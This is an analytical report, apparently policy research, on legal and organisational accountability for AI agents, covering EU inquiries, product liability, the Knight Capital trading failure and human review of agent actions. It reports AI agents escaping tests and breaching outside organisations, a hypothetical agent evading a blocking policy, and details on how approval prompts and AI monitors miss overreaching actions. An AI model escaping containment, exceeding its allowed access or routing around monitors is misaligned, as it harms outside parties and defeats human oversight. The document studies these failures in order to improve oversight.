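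The Commission's first dispute over agents concerns their developers. In summer 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. On 14 October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said its AI Office had sent requests for information under the Act. She did not name the recipients (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026), but Euronews identified them as OpenAI and Anthropic (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Both companies had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office considered insufficient.

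On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that a Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. A formal investigation could lead to a fine of up to 3% of a company's annual sales.

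It is unclear whether the EU AI Act applies to these incidents. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. The exclusion is meant to support innovation and respect the freedom of science (recital 25). Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that it clearly covers these incidents. He calls it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent enters service by escaping from a test, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable once an escaped model affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

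Scannell's reading is closer to the wording, since the exclusion depends on when the activity takes place and not on where its effects are felt. The Commission's reading better serves the Act's purpose, because people outside a test need protection whether or not the developer meant to involve them. Under the same article, the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but an accidental escape is not clearly testing of that kind.

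A retailer that trials an agent on real customers would find it much harder to rely on the AI Act's exclusion, because it has chosen to let the agent affect outsiders. A developer that is not covered by the Act may still be subject to other laws. According to Bot Mutiny, a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime law over the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

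### Defective software and disclosure of evidence

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone harmed by defective software can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer also remains responsible for defects caused by its updates or by its failure to supply necessary security updates.

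The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. A customer whose family photographs an agent deleted might be able to claim under it, but the customer with the rejected refund could not. The claim would normally be against the company that made the agent. A business that develops a product for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, so a retailer whose own engineers built the agent could face a claim too.

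Under the directive, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose the evidence it holds. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective, although the manufacturer can try to rebut this. This goes further than Moffatt, where the tribunal chose to draw an inference from missing evidence. The claimant must still prove the damage and its connection to the defect, but a court can presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

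### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore gives deployers much more specific advice about agents, but does not make it compulsory. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's launch statement, presents the framework as guidance and says that humans are "ultimately accountable". IMDA published the framework in January 2026 and updated it in May with feedback from more than 60 companies.

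Under the guidance, an organisation should assess and limit the risks before it deploys an agent, choosing suitable tasks and restricting the agent's tools and data. It should make people meaningfully accountable by dividing responsibilities clearly, within the organisation and with its suppliers, and by deciding when a person must approve an action. It should apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, with testing before launch and monitoring afterwards. It should also tell users what the agent can do and what they are responsible for, and train employees who work with it.

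The advice that one central system should issue and track agents' identities belongs to the first dimension. IMDA presents identity management mainly as a way to keep agents' actions traceable and controllable. The second dimension comes closer to accountability in Bovens's sense, but the guidance is voluntary, so a customer cannot sue a company merely for ignoring it.

The framework could still matter in court. Judges often look at industry practice when they decide what reasonable care required, so a claimant could cite IMDA's recommendations as evidence of what careful deployers do. The retailer could also cite them in its defence if it had followed them.

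### Regimes that name an individual

Financial regulation goes further than a company's own list of named owners. Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, regulators approve the people in a firm's most senior roles, and the firm must give the regulator a statement of what each one is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in one of these people's areas, the regulator can take action against them personally, but it must show that they failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in their position.

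The bank TSB's failed computer migration in 2018 shows how this applies to outsourced work. TSB relied on a sister company to build and test its new platform, and many customers lost access to their accounts after the move. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 after finding that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that the bank managed and supervised its supplier properly. A senior manager who relied on an AI supplier's assurances without checking them could face similar criticism.

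The head of customer service named in the retailer's registry answers to their own managers, and the retailer can replace the name whenever it likes. A senior manager at a bank must also answer to an outside regulator that can question and punish them. The regime resembles Thompson's proposal for overseers who answer for how an organisation works. It does not guarantee that a senior manager understands the agents, but it gives them a strong personal reason to learn how they work.

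Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, financial institutions such as banks will be able to meet their duty to monitor high-risk AI systems by complying with the internal governance requirements of EU financial law.

### Does a mediator lower the deployer's liability or raise it?

None of the rules above requires a deployer to run a central mediator, although US regulators require brokers to check automated orders before they reach the market. A deployer that installs one voluntarily might hope that a court would count it as reasonable care, but might also worry that the mediator proves how much control the deployer had.

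A mediator should make little difference to whether a deployer is held responsible for its agents. The tribunal in Moffatt held Air Canada responsible because the chatbot was part of its website, without asking how closely the airline supervised it. A deployer is unlikely to escape that responsibility by leaving its agents unsupervised, and in California it could not use their autonomy as a defence.

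A mediator can help more in showing that the deployer took care. The retailer could show the limits it set, the requests it blocked and the approvals its staff gave, whereas Air Canada offered no such evidence. But the safeguard has to address the harm that occurred. A mediator that enforced payment limits would not have stopped Air Canada's chatbot from misdescribing the fare rules, and a court that heard about those limits could fairly ask who had checked the chatbot's answers.

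A mediator arguably raises what is expected of the deployer because it can make precautions cheaper. Under the formula Judge Learned Hand gave in the American case United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), an omission is careless if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose the retailer has a 3% chance each year of an agent sending out a file of customer details, at a cost of £500,000. The expected loss is £15,000 a year. Adding a check to each of 200 separate agents might cost £200 a year per agent, or £40,000 in total, so omitting the checks would not be careless on this test. If a mediator were already in place, the retailer might be able to protect all 200 agents with one new rule costing £1,000, and it would be careless not to add it.

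Courts seldom do this calculation so literally, but neglecting a cheap precaution is harder to excuse than neglecting an expensive one. Without a mediator, the retailer could still face a claim. One mediator can guard against many kinds of harm, so a claimant could argue that the retailer should have bought one.

Some of the EU's rules also make duties depend on control. Under Article 26, a deployer must ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and representative, and must keep the logs it controls. Routing an agent through a central system may bring more of both under the deployer's control. However, a separate mediator's records might not count, because the article refers to logs that the high-risk system itself generates. The Digital Omnibus similarly sets higher expectations for providers "retaining effective control" over their systems, but only in explaining its ban on AI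 that makes sexual images of people without consent.

The knowledge a deployer gains from its mediator may matter more than the control. Suppose a retailer's audit record shows that its agent was blocked 30 times in one month from emailing customer details to strangers, and the 31st attempt gets through by a route the policy missed. The retailer would struggle to convince a Californian court that the leak was unforeseeable. If the agent were a high-risk system in the EU, the earlier attempts might have given the retailer reason to suspend it and inform the authorities. If someone had investigated after the second attempt and closed the other route, the same record would be good evidence of care.

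## Did a compulsory checkpoint keep automated trading answerable?

Since July 2011, the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required brokers that trade directly on an exchange to check orders before they reach it. The rule covers orders that software generates in a fraction of a second as well as those a person types. It therefore provides fifteen years of experience with a legal duty to mediate machines' actions centrally, including a major failure in its second year.

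### What the rule requires

A broker sends its orders to an exchange under its own identifier. By 2010 many brokers were lending their identifiers to customers such as hedge funds. Under an arrangement called naked access, a customer's orders went straight to the exchange without any check, and the broker might not know what was being traded in its name. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), brokers were already legally responsible for all trading under their identifiers. The rule it introduced left that responsibility unchanged but required brokers to control the trading.

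The SEC was worried about speed. It imagined a faulty algorithm sending 1,000 orders a second, with an average order of 300 shares at $20 each. If nobody noticed for two minutes, the algorithm would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

The US federal rule *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker to reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit. The broker must also reject orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of range or they duplicate other orders. The credit and capital limits apply to running totals, so a broker may have to reject an ordinary order because of earlier ones.

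These financial checks must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a broker cannot rely on a hedge fund's promise to police itself. The broker may hand some checks on legal compliance to a customer that is also a registered broker and knows the end customer better. The broker must first investigate thoroughly and sign a written contract, and it remains responsible overall.

At least once a year, the broker must review whether its controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. The broker must keep the certificate, records of the review and a written description of the controls, which help SEC examiners check compliance. The pre-trade checks are a form of complete mediation, but the paperwork comes closer to accountability in Bovens's sense, because an outside body can examine it and impose penalties.

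### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its failure on 1 August 2012 began with software it had stopped using nine years earlier. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes what happened.

Knight's router, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller orders for the exchanges. It had once used a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight retired Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 its engineers moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg would still stop.

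In July 2012 Knight installed new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. The engineers meant to delete Power Peg, and they reused the software switch that had once turned it on. But a technician did not copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the technician's work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

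When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth server, the reused switch turned on Power Peg, which kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares. Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million.

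### Why Knight's safeguards did not stop the orders

Knight had several checks for mistaken orders before the router, and they correctly let through 212 ordinary customer orders. But it had no adequate check on what came out of the router, which could turn one order into thousands. Another part of Knight's system registered that the customers' orders were complete but did not tell the router. The router's price limit did not apply to these orders because Knight had received them before the market opened and meant them for the opening auction.

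The same thing could happen to the retailer in the earlier example. Suppose its mediator approves the £180 refund for the coat, and a faulty connection to the payment system then pays it 500 times. The audit record would show one refund, properly approved by a supervisor. To catch the fault, the retailer would need to compare the payments leaving its systems with those it had approved.

Knight also had a warning before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", which left time to find the fault. But Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, staff generally did not read such messages when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

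Once trading began, senior staff used PMON, Knight's main tool for monitoring risk, and saw a large position building up. PMON showed trades only after they had happened, and Knight had not connected it to the system that sent orders. It raised no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so anyone watching had to remember them. It also lagged when trading was heavy.

The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit. If they built up at a steady pace, the account passed that limit in less than a second. An automatic stop at that point could have kept the loss small, but Knight had not linked the account to any control that could block orders.

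Knight's engineers tried to fix the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven working servers, which turned on Power Peg there too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

### What Knight had certified

Knight had assessed its controls before the rule took effect and concluded that they complied. Staff mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, or whether PMON could stop an order.

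Knight's written description at first left out one of its largest trading groups. It also omitted a market-making desk until July 2012, although that desk had lost nearly $7.5 million on mistaken trades in October 2011 after using test data in live trading. Knight fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed the annual certificate. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements, and all of them believed that Knight complied. Because of a drafting error that nobody noticed, he certified only that Knight had "processes" for complying, not that its controls complied. Correct wording would not have stopped Power Peg. The more serious problem was that all nine were willing to vouch for controls that nobody had properly tested.

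### The penalty and Varma's objection

The SEC (2013) announced that October that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant to review its controls, without admitting or denying the findings. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so the loss gave other brokers a much stronger incentive to check their routers.

J. R. Varma, in *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, accepts the SEC's criticism of how Knight installed software but doubts much of the rest. Varma argues that Knight made its two biggest mistakes before the SEC adopted the rule in 2010, by leaving the old code in place in 2003 and failing to retest it in 2005. The remaining mistake was the technician's failure to copy a file, and Varma suggests that the SEC found it awkward to impose a $12 million fine for that alone. Varma thinks the SEC therefore added a long list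 of other alleged failings, and that many of them do not hold up.

Varma cites the finding that the router lacked adequate checks of its own as an example. Programmers do not normally repeat a check in every part of a program, just as a bank's website does not ask customers for their password at every step after they log in.

The comparison is unconvincing because a password check would give the same result each time, whereas the router turned customers' orders into new ones that nobody had checked. Comparing the router's output with its input would have been a new check. The objection about dates is stronger, but the old code was still running on Knight's servers a year after the rule took effect, and the SEC penalised Knight only for its controls from July 2011 onwards.

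However, the SEC broadly interpreted a rule that asks for "reasonably designed" controls. The law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* noted that the SEC had not issued formal guidance on the rule, and that some of the SEC's findings resembled requirements in a regulation it had proposed but not yet adopted. Brokers could have worked out from the rule that they needed a capital limit that blocked orders, but it was less obvious that they needed a second technician to check each software installation.

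### Prevention and answerability

The rule did not prevent Knight's loss, although Knight might have avoided most of it by following the rule. It is hard to establish how many other runaway algorithms the rule has stopped, because it does not require brokers to publish the orders they reject. It did outlaw naked access, in which a broker lets customers' orders reach an exchange unchecked.

A check is not enough if its limit is badly set. Exchanges brought cases under the rule in 2011 and 2012, and the SEC brought more after Knight. In 2015 Goldman Sachs paid $7 million over roughly 16,000 mispriced options orders. Merrill Lynch paid $12.5 million in 2016 after the SEC found that it had set some limits far too high to be useful. For one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, Merrill allowed single orders of up to 5 million shares.

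Similar problems persist. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), from the industry body that supervises US brokers, describes firms that set unreasonable limits or exempted some types of order from price checks. Some could not show why they had chosen their limits. Others lacked adequate procedures for approving and reversing temporary increases, or relied on suppliers' tools they did not understand. FINRA does not count these failings, so it is unclear how common they are.

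The rule did more for answerability after the event. The SEC had to show only that Knight's controls fell short of an existing duty, not that anyone had intended harm or which of several engineers was most to blame. It could compare Knight's own documents with that duty, publish what it found and impose a penalty, so Knight was held accountable in Bovens's full sense.

The accountability still had limits. The SEC published its order more than 14 months after the event. The order was against the company alone and treated the chief executive's defective certificate as the company's violation. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading while the price moved by over 10%, so some other traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have. The SEC acknowledged this in its order, but Knight was accountable to the SEC rather than to those traders.

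The investigators deserve much of the credit for this. Knight's compliance documents had left out important systems, and some of the most damaging evidence came from emails that Knight had never intended as a safeguard. Knight's own reviewers passed it in 2011, and they would have done so again if no one else had checked.

### AI agents in the stock market

The market access rule applies to an AI agent's orders much as it does to anyone else's. A broker that gives a customer "or any other person" access to an exchange must check the resulting orders, however the customer chose them. The Next Web's *Robinhood is letting AI agents trade stocks* raises the question of whether autonomous trades satisfy the required pre-trade checks. They can, since the rule does not require a person to approve each order. But the checks do not test whether a trade is sensible, so an agent could misread a news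 story, put a customer's savings into the wrong company and still pass every check.

The brokerage Robinhood lets customers connect an outside AI agent to a dedicated account. The legal article *Agents at the Gate* (LexBlog, 2026) explains that the agent can see all of a customer's accounts but can trade only with the money in the dedicated one. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* describes a default approval step for each trade, but customers can let the agent trade without it. Robinhood's terms make the customer responsible for whatever the agent does.

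A contract between Robinhood and its customers does not settle what either owes a regulator. The lawyers give the example of spoofing, which means placing an order while intending to cancel it before anyone can accept it. Spoofing is illegal in US futures markets, but the offence depends on intent. If an agent places and cancels orders in this pattern without being told to, it is unclear whose intent a court would examine. A limit on order size would not prevent this, because every order could be small.

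In June 2026 seven House Democrats, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), sent the SEC 13 questions about such services. They asked whether a broker's duties change when a customer uses an outside agent, what liability the agent's developer bears, and whether the SEC had required limits on order size or records of transactions. They also worried that agents trained on similar data might all trade the same way at once, which no broker could detect by checking its own customers' orders. They asked for answers by 31 July, but the blog elmerdata.ai reported finding no public reply as of 13 August.

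FINRA has said more about the agents that brokers use themselves, but it has mostly offered advice. In December 2025 it warned that agents might exceed their authority and that their reasoning could be hard to audit, and it suggested that firms consider how to track and restrict what agents do. It discussed the market access rule separately, without connecting it to agents. When FINRA asked firms for feedback, InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* noted that there were no formal rule changes yet.

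FINRA's next annual report, published on 7 December 2026, is firmer. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), a quarter of FINRA's member firms have now reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA's suggested practices include detailed logs, clear authority to shut agents down, and no agent access to systems that trade, make payments or change accounts. It suggests keeping agents off trading systems even though automated orders have been subject to compulsory checks for fifteen years.

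### What other organisations can copy

The market access rule depends on some features of trading. Every order has a price and a size, so a broker can add up its exposure in dollars. The broker can also compare each order with an independent market price. And orders reach an exchange only through a broker's connections. Refunds share many of these features, but most other tasks agents do for a retailer lack them.

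| | Share order | Refund | Email or software change |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to measure its size | Number of shares times price | Amount in pounds | No common unit |
| What to compare it with | Current market price | What the customer paid | Depends on the content and purpose |
| What a running total reveals | Total financial exposure | Total paid out | Little, since one message can expose thousands of people |
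| How it leaves the organisation | Connections to exchanges | Mostly the payment system | Email, chat, shared files, suppliers' systems and many other routes |

The retailer could copy the rule fairly closely for refunds. Suppose its 60,000 daily requests normally lead to £2.4 million in payments, and it sets an automatic stop at £3 million. If a fault repeated the £180 coat refund as fast as Knight was trading, about 1,500 times a second, payments would reach the stop in roughly 11 seconds. The retailer would lose up to £3 million, a painful amount but much less than it could lose in 45 minutes. A stop based on payments per minute would be faster still.

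The same stop would miss the £5 overpayments in the earlier example, because they would add little more than 1% to normal payments, too little to stand out from ordinary variation in trade. Limits on totals are good at catching sudden runaway activity but often miss steady mistakes.

The retailer could limit how many emails an agent sends in an hour, but a single email with the customer database attached would stay within any limit. If the retailer blocked attachments, an agent might paste the same details into a chat or a shared document. A separate mediator for each route would not solve this unless someone combined their records. FINRA has found the same weakness even in trading, where some brokers rely on several separate control systems and fail to consider a customer's activity across all of them.

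The rule's demands on management are easier to copy. The retailer could keep control of its own limits instead of accepting a supplier's defaults, record why it chose each limit, and make sure temporary increases expire. Its chief executive could also certify the controls every year, but this would add little accountability unless someone outside the company could demand the certificate and penalise a false one.

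The market access rule also sets specific limits for orders, but Knight's failure began with a software installation, which has no price or size for such limits to measure. To criticise the installation, the SEC had to rely on the rule's general requirement for reasonable controls. AI agents now routinely install software, and a mediator monitoring the technician's work would have recorded seven successful installations and no forbidden action.

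## Can people review agents' actions at the rate agents act?

When a mediator escalates an action, the safeguard depends on how well the reviewer judges that action. Suppose the retailer's policy escalates 2% of its agents' 60,000 daily actions, or 1,200 cases a day. A reviewer needs about three minutes to read the messages, check the order and compare the claim with the returns policy. The retailer therefore needs 60 hours of reviewing a day, or ten people reviewing for six hours each.

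If it has three reviewers, they have 18 hours a day between them, or 54 seconds per case. If the 720 needless stops a day implied by the Aegis tests joined the same queue, each case would get 34 seconds. If the reviewers insisted on three minutes per case, they would finish 360 of the 1,200 cases and leave 840 customers waiting. Another 1,200 cases would be due the next day, so most people in that position would speed up.

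### Who decides when the approver is too busy

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish the right to decide (formal authority) from effective control over decisions (real authority). They argue that a boss chooses the option she prefers when she knows the options, but otherwise does best to approve whatever her subordinate proposes, because she might pick something worse herself. The subordinate then has real authority without any formal authority. Overload and urgency both make this more likely, and the retailer's reviewers face a lot of both.

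If the three reviewers examine 360 cases properly and approve the other 840 without properly checking them, the agents effectively decide 70% of the escalated cases. The audit record would still show a supervisor's approval for each of those 840. Telling the reviewers to be more careful would not help much, because they are behaving sensibly. If they believe the agents are right 98 times in 100, approving is more likely to be correct than guessing.

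An approver who almost never refuses can still have power. The forum post *Rubber stamp errors* points out that the possibility of refusal may stop a subordinate from proposing anything unacceptable. This works with an employee who has learned what the boss turns down, but it works with a refund agent only if someone uses the refusals to change the agent's instructions or training.

### How people answer permission prompts

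The best data on approvals come from coding agents, which often ask a programmer for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts. That figure by itself shows little about how carefully users review the prompts, since most of the commands are probably safe.

Anthropic's experiment is more informative. The company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts. At 54 seconds a case, a reviewer at the retailer would finish 50 cases in 45 minutes.

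Anthropic published these results while announcing that an automated check would replace most prompts, so it had a reason to want human review to look bad. The testers also had no code of their own at risk. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people, some of whom may have been quicker to click. Professional refund reviewers might do much better than 13.6%, but the retailer would be unwise to assume so without testing them.

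The same users are much choosier about plans, rejecting 39% of those the agent submits for approval. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than danger, but people seem to engage more with one substantial decision than with a stream of small ones.

Experienced users approve fewer actions individually. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the coding agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a less favourable reading, stressing that experienced users do not intervene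 much more often.

Users' reasons for interrupting support the more sceptical reading. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some corrections may have prevented damage, but Anthropic did not measure how many harmful actions users failed to interrupt.

### Why attentive reviewers miss errors

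Giving the reviewers more time would help, but less than the retailer might hope, because automation bias affects even people who are trying to do the job well. Small features of a screen can strengthen it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions on an annotation task. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The retailer's approvals screen has the same fault if reviewers can approve with one click but must write a paragraph to reject. IMDA suggests asking reviewers for a written justification before they approve or reject a high-risk action, which at least makes the effort equal.

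In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with a coding agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

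One of the defects was in code that was meant to subtract refunds from a customer's running total but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants found this defect in 75% of cases, more often than most of the other defects.

In 65 of the 71 cases where participants missed the defect, they had done more than the compulsory check, so laziness does not explain the misses. But in 23 cases the only extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own work. In five others, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect but did not recognise it. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, so time matters, but a reviewer also has to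 know what to look for.

A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task where the checks had failed, but only one of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. All 11 cases came from six people, so this is weak evidence that the alertness fades. The effect of feedback may last longer. After participants saw their results for the first three tasks, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could account for some of the increase.

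Reviewers may also lose the skills they need. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who supervise automation practise the underlying work less and become worse at judging it. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and adding deliberate friction at important points. The retailer could have its reviewers settle some claims from scratch every week.

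Making reviewers decide before they see the AI's recommendation is a stronger kind of friction. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) summarises research which found that this reduces over-reliance, but that people prefer and trust designs without it. This friction also takes the full three minutes every time, so the retailer could use it only for a small share of cases.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

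Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that oversight rules can do harm when people cannot perform the oversight. Requiring human approval gives a false sense of security, which helps a government agency adopt a flawed system it might otherwise have rejected. The agency and the vendor can then avoid accountability for the system's harm by blaming the person who operated it.

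The retailer's board could make this mistake. Suppose it would never have let agents pay £400 refunds on their own, but agreed once it heard that a supervisor approves each one. If the supervisor has 54 seconds for each refund, the board has accepted most of the risk it meant to avoid.

Some oversight rules require more than a person's presence. The EU AI Act, for example, requires deployers to support the people who oversee high-risk systems, and three people sharing 1,200 cases a day arguably lack that support. But the Act sets no maximum caseload and no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch, so a deployer could appear to comply for a long time before anyone tested whether its reviewers catch errors.

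Weak oversight is still usually better than none. Anthropic's testers stopped 143 dangerous commands. This doesn't undermine Green's argument, which is about what an organisation permits because it has oversight. Catching 13.6% of dangerous actions is a useful addition if an agent is already safe enough to launch, but a poor reason to launch one that isn't.

A more persuasive defence of human approval is that it gives the customer someone who can listen, explain and change the decision, even if that person is no more accurate than the agent. This is close to what Bovens means by accountability. However, it only works if the approver has understood the case, and a supervisor who spent a few seconds on a refund cannot explain the decision.

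Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. The public is unlikely to review a shop's refund software, but the requirement for evidence also suits the retailer, which could test its reviewers before launch and show the board how many errors they caught.

### Choosing what to escalate

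The obvious remedy for an overloaded reviewer is to send them fewer, more important cases. IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as an agent choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. At Dayos, an engineer must approve the agent's fix for about 30% of IT tickets. The agent first checks the logs, identifies the probable cause and writes a short summary with its proposal for the engineer to judge.

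Dayos's proportions would not suit the retailer. Sending 30% of its 60,000 daily actions for approval would mean 18,000 reviews, or 900 hours of work. Selecting actions by reversibility would not reduce the number of reviews much either, because almost every refund is awkward to recover once paid. The retailer would have to decide what to review mainly by the amount and by signs that a claim is unusual.

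The retailer could instead base the limit on how many cases its staff can review. Eighteen hours allow 360 three-minute reviews, or 0.6% of actions, so it could raise the £100 limit until only 360 cases a day exceeded it. But the size of the team would then determine the acceptable risk. If more than 0.6% of refunds need a person's judgement, the retailer should hire more reviewers or give the agents less to do.

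Standing permissions also reduce the queue of actions awaiting approval, at some risk. In Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, according to IMDA, a user's approval for editing files lasts for one session, while approval for a shell command can be permanent for that command or project. If a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, CodeBuddy can ask again. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of its agent had created standing rules for shell commands, many of them broad enough to let the agent run almost anything.

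### Checking the reviewers

IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to respond. Rare rejections or changes, or very short response times, may indicate rubber-stamping. It also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's.

Override rates are hard to interpret, though. Suppose 24 of the retailer's 1,200 escalated refund claims are invalid. A team that rejects 24 claims might have caught every invalid one, or it might have rejected 24 valid claims and paid all the invalid ones. Response times are somewhat better evidence, because Dissanayake and colleagues found that people spent much longer when they caught a defect. But reviewers who know that managers are timing them can leave a case open without working on it.

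Planting known errors gives a more direct measure, and Anthropic's experiment shows how. Each week the retailer could add 50 refunds it knows are wrong to the queue, with the payments disabled, and count the rejections. Airports test X-ray screeners in much the same way, by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of passengers' bags. The retailer should also plant some valid claims that look suspicious, or reviewers could score perfectly by rejecting anything odd.

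### When nobody is available to approve

IMDA's advice to deny an action when no approver can be reached works well for deleting a database, because the data can still be deleted later. Refusing a refund is more harmful, because the customer may be owed the money. If the retailer's reviewers took three minutes per case and the mediator refused every request they did not reach, it would turn away 840 customers a day, most with valid claims.

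Holding the refund, telling the customer why, and setting a deadline for a decision would be fairer. Still, the big advantage of either refusing or holding over approving by default is that managers will notice a shortage of reviewers when angry customers queue up. If unanswered requests were approved automatically, the same shortage could last for months without anyone complaining.

### What a sample can find

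Another approach is to let the agents act and have people check a sample afterwards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls reviewing overall performance "over the loop" and approving each decision "in the loop". It notes that over-the-loop review can handle large volumes but detects individual harm late. Sampling from all customer conversations would also let the retailer find wrongful refusals that a mediator misses.

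How much a sample reveals depends on how common the errors are. If each case has a probability *p* of being wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* cases contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The retailer might check 200 cases a day, which would take ten hours at three minutes each.

| Error rate | Expected errors in 60,000 cases | Chance that 200 cases include an error | Cases needed for a 95% chance |
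|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 (0.5%) | 300 | 63% | About 600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 60 | 18% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6 | 2% | About 30,000 |

At an error rate of 0.5%, the retailer would probably find an error on the first or second day. At one in 10,000, it would expect to wait about 50 days to find one. That wait may be tolerable if the error is a £5 overpayment, but not if it is an email containing the whole customer database.

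These figures assume that the checker recognises every error. If checkers caught only 39% of errors, as in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the 63% would fall to 33%. The retailer can improve its chances of catching errors by checking more of the cases where they are likely or expensive, such as those under a new returns policy. It still needs to check some cases at random to find errors that nobody anticipated.

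### Review by another AI model

Since August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent has by default used an AI model to review risky actions for many subscribers, instead of asking the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design. A quick filter checks each action that is not on a list of safe ones, and blocks when in doubt. If the filter flags an action, the model checks it again, this time reasoning before it decides. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it to approve an action. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system hands over to a person, or ends the session if nobody is there.

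This process wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, but with so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

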